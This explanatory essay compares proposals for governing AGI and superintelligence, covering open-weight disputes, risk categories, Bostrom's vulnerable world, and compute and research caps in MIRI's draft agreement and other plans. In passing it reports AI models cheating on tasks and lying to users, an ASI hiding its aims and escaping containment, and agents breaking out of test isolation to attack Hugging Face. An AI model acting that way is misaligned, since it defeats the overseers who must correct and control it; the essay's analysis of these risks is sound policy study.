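# Why proposals for a post-AGI order prohibit different things

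## Prohibition lists, threat models and cruxes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Researchers, campaigners and companies have published plans for keeping the world stable once such systems exist or come within reach. Most of these plans include prohibitions, which differ widely. Some would stop anyone from building more capable AI. Others would restrict who may have it, or keep any one company or state from gaining too much power through it.

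Publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone with enough hardware run the model and alter it. Copies spread quickly after release, and removing the safeguards takes little skill or money, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*; Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosts thousands of variants without their original safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay on the 2026 dispute, concludes that nobody can permanently secure such a model against terrorists who want to use it or against the AI itself turning on people.

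Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes those risks seriously but still objects to central control of access, because a handful of private companies would then decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, considers concentrated power a fundamental AI risk that only wider access can reduce. A letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), which has a commercial interest in the outcome, likewise presents open weights as part of giving Americans more control over the technology they depend on. Publishing model weights, which a plan designed to stop terrorists would make an offence, is therefore a safeguard in a plan designed to limit a few overly powerful companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* takes a position in between, permitting powerful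 open models by default and restricting them only where they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

Three terms help in comparing these proposals. A prohibition list is the set of acts or outcomes that a proposal would have an order prevent once AGI exists or is within reach. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a catastrophe, by which steps, and where someone could stop those steps. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change what its holder wants prohibited. In the dispute over open weights, one candidate for a crux is the belief that users can always remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Someone who opposes publication for that reason alone would have to drop the objection if engineers found safeguards that no user could remove. A supporter who values open weights for spreading power would have to reconsider if only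 a few companies owned enough chips to run the models. The belief that powerful AI is dangerous is not a crux in this dispute, since Konwinski accepts it and still wants openness.

Most published lists deal with the transition to AGI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium to halt what its introduction calls a race to "godlike AI", and uses the terms AGI, human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence almost interchangeably. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, describes its mission as getting humanity safely through the transition to a world with smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's later draft agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would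 halt progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research.

After AGI arrives, a limit on training would still have a purpose, because it could hold off ASI, but it would no longer cover the whole danger. Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, the rules must also cover running models, which takes more invasive controls. Bans on stealing or publishing weights would matter more, because there would be weights worth stealing. Bans on monopoly would also still apply, and arguably only start to matter then, because nobody can monopolise AGI before it exists. A rule that only forbids building AGI would already have failed, and its supporters would need another one.

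### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) added a third category, structural risk. In an accident, an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, and the clearest cases are malicious, such as making a convincing fake video to disrupt an election. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, putting even competent, well-meaning people under pressure to do something dangerous.

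Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk is nuclear deterrence. A state that can strike back after an attack has less reason to fire early. AI might help its rivals track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from attack, which would give each side a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war could happen without any AI weapons and with every AI system working as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the European railways before 1914. On a well-known but disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause a war that few had planned.

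Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the older categories, misuse and accidents, both focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Remedies then target that step too. A government worried about misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while one worried about accidents tries to make engineers more careful or competent. From the structural perspective, changing one person often leaves the risk in place because the next person faces the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

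Later writers on catastrophic risk often use "misalignment", meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, where the 2019 division used "accident". The new word is narrower, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow has had an accident without pursuing any goal of its own. People also argued at length about the connotations of "accident" under a post by the AI researcher David Krueger. Rob Bensinger complained there that the word sounds minor, since people also use it for a broken plate. He objected to substitutes such as "recklessness" too, because a researcher who does not feel reckless will conclude that the warning is about somebody else, and attention will shift from the AI's properties to its developers' psychology. "Misalignment" avoids that problem because it describes a property of the system without assigning blame.

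In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) rejected the whole division, arguing that most existential risk (x-risk) from AI is structural, like climate change. He argued that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants. He expects people to act out of ordinary selfishness, accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves.

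Several commenters disagreed with Krueger about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth said that an industrial accident usually *is* a painfully obvious risk that somebody failed to reduce. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse, as if nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents suggests the solution is more careful developers, when incentives push developers towards less care. Steven Byrnes defended a distinction between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does what they never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that every warning about AI is about villains. But he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every case. Neither word fits if two countries fight a war with AGIs that follow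 orders and humanity dies in the crossfire.

Accidents, misuse and structural risks overlap. Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 was an accident with a structural cause. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, adds a case of misuse with a structural cause, in which researchers release a language model because their reputations depend on publishing, and others use it for mass misinformation. On this account, structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, so asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense. Bensinger mentioned a would-be dictator who builds an AI to seize power and loses control of it. He would count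 this as an accident, because the dictator's aims no longer matter once the AI does something else.

The objection holds against treating the headings as separate categories, but it is weaker against using them to explain prohibitions. The dictator's case could equally justify a ban on seizing power or a ban on building the AI, and choosing between them requires knowing which could be enforced in time.

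### From capability to harm

A catastrophe that involves AI usually needs several things to happen in order:

**building a capability → obtaining it → using it → harm**

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can design a pathogen. A terrorist group gets hold of the weights, uses the model to make the pathogen and releases it, and people die. A government could forbid the training, forbid the laboratory from sharing the weights, or forbid making pathogens and try to catch the group in the act. It could also leave the AI unregulated and stockpile vaccines to prevent deaths if a pathogen is released.

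The later in the chain a ban falls, the less it restricts people who mean no harm. Forbidding the pathogen takes nothing away from honest users. Restricting access takes the model away from medical researchers as well as terrorists, and forbidding the training means that nobody has it. A prohibition list can therefore be read as showing the last link that its author believes somebody can reliably stop. An author who is confident that police will catch bioterrorists bans bioterrorism and leaves the model alone. One who thinks the police will miss a few, and that a few are enough to do the harm, restricts access to the model. One who expects the weights to leak even if the law forbids it bans building the model, because that is the only link left to stop.

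Misalignment shortens the chain of events leading to harm, because a system may itself act against people once it is running, without anyone stealing or abusing it. A rule about who may hold the system therefore gives little protection. Structural risk lengthens the chain, because something earlier, such as a race between companies or states, makes everyone build in a hurry. Stopping one developer does not help much if a rival takes its place, so authors who fear this risk target the race itself or the prize for winning it.

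The rule is a simplification, because authors also disagree about the downsides of a ban, and a cautious author may ban two links in case the later ban fails. But the rule turns a dispute about values into questions that evidence can help answer, such as whether anyone can recall published weights or whether inspectors would find a secret training run. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what collective rules of this kind need: a common definition of the problem, agreement on where the lines lie, technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. Even a strictly worded ban may not stop anything if it lacks one of these.

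### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The clearest earlier case of matching remedies to threats is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is not mainly about AI. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly themselves. He defines devastation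 as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, each with a nickname.

| Type | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it, and a few of them want to | Policing that intercepts practically every attempt, plus global governance where a state refuses to police |
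| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it | Global governance able to forbid the destructive use and to inspect |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up to devastation | Global governance that makes every state regulate; closer surveillance only where the acts are hard to observe or control |
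| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its users go ahead in the honest belief that the benefits are larger | More caution and risk assessment, which Bostrom considers weak |

(The strangelets come from an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.)

"Easy nukes" illustrates the chain. An actual atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, so governments can focus on the "obtaining" link by restricting access to these materials. This has worked fairly well. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one. Suppose instead that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and because a physicist couldn't persuade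 colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Controlling the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Deterrence would fail too, because Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be beyond deterring, and a few hundred such people, each destroying a city, would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The remaining option is to catch people between preparing the act and carrying it out. Destroying a city is already illegal, so this requires no new prohibition, only enforcement of the existing one. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones whose feed an AI monitors for suspicious movements. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

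He rejects the opposite end of the chain, halting all invention, as a general solution because that would itself be a catastrophe. He is more open to narrow bans, and would discourage work on laser separation of uranium isotopes because it could make weapons material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy could hardly make up for that. Later authors disagree about whether advanced AI resembles uranium enrichment, a dangerous direction that the world can do without, or technology in general.

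In a footnote, Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as Type-2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody who takes greater risks. The harm comes from an unsafe AI, which most people would call misalignment, but the remedy depends on the developers' incentives. Bostrom distinguishes Type-2a from Type-0 by whether the key actors would still go ahead if they could coordinate. An enforceable agreement solves the problem if AI developers would stop given a guarantee that their rivals would stop too. But if they would go ahead regardless because they believe their system is safe, the same agreement would permit the launch. Whether developers would stop is therefore a crux, and two people with the same fear of misaligned AI can disagree about it.

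Bostrom claims that policing and global governance would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but not that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. He deliberately leaves out most of the case against them, though he names the chief dangers: surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also warns against waiting, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning before it is needed could be as short as hours or days.

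One possible enforcer of a prohibition list is a singleton, which Bostrom defined in an earlier note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006), as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that only enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. A unipolar world has a single dominant power, which may or may not be secure enough to count as a singleton. In a multipolar world, several powers can check one another. One of them could become dominant by gaining a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Bostrom likes that a singleton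 can solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve, such as ending an arms race. His main worry is that a bad singleton has no neighbours to outcompete it, take in its emigrants or intervene, as neighbours can when a single state goes bad. In the 2019 paper he accepts that one superpower able to force a rescue plan on everybody else would be enough to solve the vulnerable-world problem. Anyone who fears that superpower more than the black ball will want to prohibit its rise too.

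## Why fear of misalignment leads to bans on building more capable AI

If a superintelligence pursues goals that nobody gave it, its builder's good intentions make no difference to what happens. People who expect this outcome therefore want to forbid anyone from building one, for any purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which sets out what governments would have to prohibit if the book is right.

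### The premises

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, broke the book's argument into four claims while testing a method for making such decisions:

1. Developers can reach ASI with current techniques, because AI grows more capable as they add computing power and data, and nothing blocks the way.
2. The resulting system would not be aligned with human survival. Its developers can neither fully specify its goals nor inspect them, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to seek power. It need not be hostile, since indifference to people would be enough to kill them.
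3. Such a system would overpower the people overseeing it and escape any attempt to contain it.
4. The first failure would be final. Nobody can learn from an extinction, and a system that hid its aims until people had already lost control would give no usable warning.

The owner's intentions drop out at the second claim, so licensing only responsible companies would not remove the danger.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to create ASI, whatever the developer's purpose. By contrast, the international protocol on blinding laser weapons bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, which would not stop someone from making such a weapon by accident. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce ASI, the draft also forbids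 activities that "materially advance" towards it.

Much of the evidence bears on the second claim. An automated training process produces an AI model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and engineers cannot read a goal off those numbers or type one in. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have yet to solve much easier problems. Users can still get round a model's restrictions by how they word their requests, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Barrett and colleagues list experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The agent was a small, narrow system, and researchers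 dispute how far the result applies to large language models. People can also lose control of systems well short of ASI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, though that loss of control was not permanent.

The first claim rests on the trend of capability rising with computing power. Barrett and colleagues accept that this trend has held so far, but question whether it will continue all the way to ASI. They also suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the argument as a whole.

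The case for a halt does not need certainty, however. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who gave the first of the four claims a probability of 56 per cent, and each later claim the same probability if the earlier ones were true, would put the risk at about 10 per cent (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.098). Finding each step doubtful is therefore not enough to reject the case. A sceptic could show that some step is very unlikely, or attack the remedy, where the book is weaker. Before signing a treaty, governments would also need to believe that it is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it must come now, and Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues both points far less fully.

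Rejecting one of the four claims often leads to a different prohibition. If developers could reliably set an ASI's goals, the main danger would come from its owner's intentions, and the case for a ban would rest on preventing misuse and monopoly. If people could survive the first failure, governments could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, by investigating each accident and tightening the rules.

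### MIRI's draft agreement

The ban has to cover every country because the danger does not depend on who builds ASI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China that was not enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until the next developer caught up. Their draft starts with those two countries, which form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries then join. A technical body under the Council coordinates inspections and can adjust the limits. The draft allows sanctions against anyone who persists in trying to build ASI and, as a last resort, forcible disruption of the project.

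The training limits are measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. Runs of up to 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

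This is a low ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much, because the draft caps further training of any existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, so they chose a number that leaves a margin for error. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below what states already have.

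Limits on training would do little if developers could train in secret, so the draft also controls hardware. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips made for AI work, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. States would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above this limit and gather them in monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them for customers.

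The limit of 16 is a compromise, because a higher one would be easier to enforce but would let people do more in secret. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also considered a much harsher rule, destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might leave a country that broke the agreement needing a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of running existing AI. Even people who accept all four premises have to decide how much useful AI to give up for a larger margin of safety.

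The halt has no fixed end and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, which governments would have to settle. These include an alignment research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods work for ASI, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a globally monitored project to build ASI. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Since the Council can amend the agreement only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. A state may withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, during which the other members can make sure it does not keep the means to build ASI.

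### Why the draft also bans research

A cap on computing limits AI capability less each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year.

The effect on a small cluster is easy to work out. In FP8, a number format that trades precision for speed, one H100 performs at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose that training achieves 50 per cent of that, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then manage

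16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years. Someone with the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could reach the forbidden level, but it would be impractical.

If algorithms improve threefold a year for four years, the total gain is 3⁴ = 81. An equally capable model would then need only 10²⁴ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. Two or three months later, the requirement would drop below 10²² FLOP, and the developer would no longer have to report the run. With the agreement's thresholds unchanged, anyone with half a million dollars could legally train a model as capable as those the agreement was written to stop.

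Governments could respond by shrinking the permitted cluster. To keep the original two-year delay, they would have to cut the limit after four years from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one (16 ÷ 81). MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a fifth of an H100 has roughly the capacity of a home computer. Inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's machines, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

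Progress may be faster than that. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, the two years shrink to 12 days after one year. Large gains can also come from a single advance. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, enough to cut two years to a little over three months.

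Progress might be slower under a cap than the historical rates in the example, which come from a period when researchers could test their ideas in ever larger training runs. Scher and colleagues also do not expect the model in the example to be dangerous, since they deliberately set the 10²⁴ cap below the level that worries them. The calculation measures how fast the cap loses its effect, but nobody knows how far above the cap the danger begins.

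The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. States must not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and report a common belief that a few hundred of them are critical.

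They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, though it has been done before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. Nobody has settled whether that is constitutional.

### Once a dangerous model exists

The draft lets people run existing models because Scher and colleagues believe those models are not dangerous enough to forbid. If somebody trained a dangerous one, the rules would also have to cover running models, which is much harder to control than training them.

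A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but according to Barnett a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. With the algorithms of 2025, training also needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow cables. But slow cables would not stop people from running a dangerous model, and they could do so on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. On larger clusters, inspectors would have to find out which model each chip was running or what people were using it for.

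Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause large-scale harm itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that could automate AI research counts even if it could do no other harm. It could discover better algorithms just by running, and these would make the training cap less effective. Interviews with human researchers would not reveal what it had found.

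Even if a developer deleted the model, other states could not be sure that every copy was gone. Developers make many copies of a model during training, spread across many chips, and save intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, because a state that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Other states would have to keep monitoring the developer, and somebody might have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

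The main argument for acting early is that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and be unable to regain it. Barnett ranks the ways this could happen by how hard they are to undo. He considers several political obstacles reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. He thinks it almost impossible to reverse continued algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI that need far less computing, or the development and release of dangerous models. The ranking is his own judgement, and he is not neutral, since he also co-wrote the draft agreement. But it is plausible, because a government can change its position on inspections more easily than it can remove an algorithm from public knowledge. He admits that nobody can say in advance where the points of no return lie, and he takes this as a reason to act sooner.

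The draft's greatest weakness may be that it dates from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of ASI just by being run. By 2026, Barnett listed the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that could remove the option of restraint. An agreement that only limits training comes too late once a model can do that research.

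### Where other proposals draw the line

Other proposals start from a similar fear but forbid less. The campaign group ControlAI published a plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

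| Proposal | What it forbids | When the ban could end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developing ASI, and AI that people cannot control | After at least 20 years |
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, or running AI above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | When states agree to raise the cap, for instance because developers can prove safety |
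| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards ASI | When alignment methods have a years-long record of success and the Council agrees |

The Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence itself and doesn't specify how anyone would recognise it in time. People who disagree about AGI or about how to measure computing can therefore all sign it. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to implement such a prohibition.

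ControlAI opposes building AI that humans can't control, and its plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions to keep anyone from developing ASI for 20 years. In the second, international bodies keep those measures from collapsing because of rogue developers or rivalry between states. Researchers would wait until the third phase to work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer powerful AI that stays under control. ControlAI wants states to coordinate this response, and sees dangers in one state imposing it on the rest.

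Aguirre sets a training cap a thousand times higher than MIRI's. He also limits how fast AI may run, because he fears systems that operate too quickly for people to manage. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s in the standard 16-bit format. Clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote overseer. The draft agreement begins monitoring clusters when they exceed 16 H100s.

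An AGI might fit under limits as high as these, and Aguirre proposes separate rules for it. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would need official approval of a safety plan before training one below the cap, and would have to guarantee before release that the risk of major harm stayed within set bounds. The developer would be liable for any harm the system did, even without negligence, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. These rules would not apply to systems that are weak, narrow or unable to act on their own. He hopes companies facing these rules will decide not to build AGI until they can make it safe.

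So Aguirre would ban ASI outright and make AGI very hard to build legally, while the draft agreement is meant to stop progress before any AGI can automate AI research. They differ partly over whether a cap on computing can by itself keep an AGI from leading to ASI. Aguirre thinks it probably can, and would have an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. But he concedes that a cap would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems needed 2.5 times less computing each year, as image recognition did. At the threefold annual rate that MIRI cites, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's 10²⁷ after a little over six years. By then his agency would have had to lower the cap to MIRI's figure of 10²⁴ just to hold capability where it started.

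### Could AI do the alignment research?

If AI systems could work out how to align their successors, a short pause might be enough, or none at all. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to automate alignment research but later disbanded the team. Automating this research is also a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. If this approach works, a long halt could do harm by stopping developers from training the systems that might solve the problem.

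Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them means taking more of the risk that the research was supposed to remove. The plan also requires either that the early AGIs are already aligned and want to help, or that people can get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and doubt that anyone could justifiably be confident of either. They accept that the plan might work if the companies worked out the details and were much more cautious than they are now, but they consider it irresponsible to rely on it with so much at stake.

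Aguirre illustrates the objection with a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover may seem to work, yet whether General Motors ends up caring for ferns will depend almost entirely on what its executives and shareholders already want. Developers could answer that, unlike the fern, they would inspect each handover and stop at the first bad one, but that assumes people can still tell a good handover from a bad one when the systems are smarter than they are. Barrett and colleagues similarly question any plan to have AI solve AI safety unless the plan also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need. A solution that only an AI could follow would be unlikely to produce the scientific consensus that both the Statement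 and the draft agreement require before lifting the ban.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the draft agreement lets people run existing models and restricts only research that leads towards ASI or undermines monitoring. Researchers could therefore use existing models for alignment work throughout the halt, though they could not train stronger ones. Much then depends on whether models too weak to be dangerous are strong enough to make real progress on alignment. If they are, the halt slows alignment research only a little and might end sooner. If only a system that can automate AI research in general is good enough, researchers could not use one to end the halt quickly, because the halt is meant to prevent such systems from being built.

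## Why fear of misuse leads to bans on access and spread

MIRI's halt would apply to every developer, because a superintelligence with goals of its own would be equally dangerous whoever built it. But an AI that does what its user asks is dangerous only when certain people use it. The same knowledge of viruses can help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist group, so a government could let the laboratory use the model and make it an offence to give the model to the terrorists.

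*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes rules of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. The nonproliferation part of their plan aims to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", above all terrorists. The plan deals with rival states separately, through deterrence.

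### The premises

The case for nonproliferation needs four premises:

1. The AI obeys its user, so the harm it does depends on what that user wants.
2. Some people want to cause mass death, and AI could give them skills they lack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to make biological weapons and failed.
3. In some fields attack is cheaper than defence, so giving everyone the same AI leaves the potential victims worse off.
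4. Responsible companies and governments can hold the capability without letting it spread.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the third premise with examples from biology and infrastructure. A virus copies itself, while a vaccine takes a long time to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. Operators of power and water systems often leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they can't easily shut the systems down for repairs. In both fields, an attacker with a new tool could do great damage before anyone used the same tool to prepare a defence.

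For this reason they reject what they call a hands-off strategy, in which the government would not restrict AI developers, chip sales or the publication of weights. Supporters of that strategy argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers. If that were true, wide access would be the safer policy even in a world with many terrorists.

### Chips, weights and users

The plan controls three things, and each control binds different people.

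| What the plan controls | What it forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Letting high-end chips reach rogue actors, or losing track of them | Chip makers, sellers and buyers |
| Model weights | Stealing, leaking or publishing the weights of models with catastrophic abilities | Developers, their staff and would-be thieves |
| What users can make a model do | Helping unvetted users with weapons of mass destruction | Companies that offer access to their models |

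Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Officials would license sales, record where the chips are and check that they stay there. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could help by confirming the chip's location. These rules would make it harder for a terrorist group to get the computing power to train a dangerous model or run one on a large scale.

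Companies would have to protect the weights from both hackers and their own employees. Hendrycks and colleagues also rule out publishing the weights of "expert-level virologists", meaning models that know as much about viruses as a specialist, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

The controls on use apply to models that companies offer as a service. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and ask customers who they are. After checking a biologist's identity and employer, the company could provide help that it would refuse an anonymous user.

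None of these rules stops a company from building the virologist model, so in that respect they are far less restrictive than MIRI's draft. They also give approved holders an advantage over everyone else, which someone who fears a coup would consider dangerous.

### When a dual-use technology should spread

Almost any useful technology has some harmful use, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to restrict them all. For dual-use technologies, those with both peaceful and harmful uses, they give a decision tree. It first asks whether the technology favours defence or attack, and then, if it favours attack, how far the harm can scale:

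- **Favours defence:** let it spread widely.
- **Favours attack, and the harm stays local:** restriction is open to debate.
- **Favours attack, and the harm can scale:** limit access.

A filter that recognises fraudulent emails, for example, gives some protection to every office that installs it, but criminals could also use a copy to test their messages before sending them. Defenders gain more than criminals do, so the filter should spread.

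A model that finds unknown flaws in software is a harder case. A browser maker can run the model on its own code, fix the flaws and send users an update within days. A water company with old control software may take years to do the same, and an attacker who finds one flaw in that software could exploit it at every plant that runs the software. The answer to the tree's first question therefore differs between the browser and the water company. One compromise is to give the model first to the people who maintain important software.

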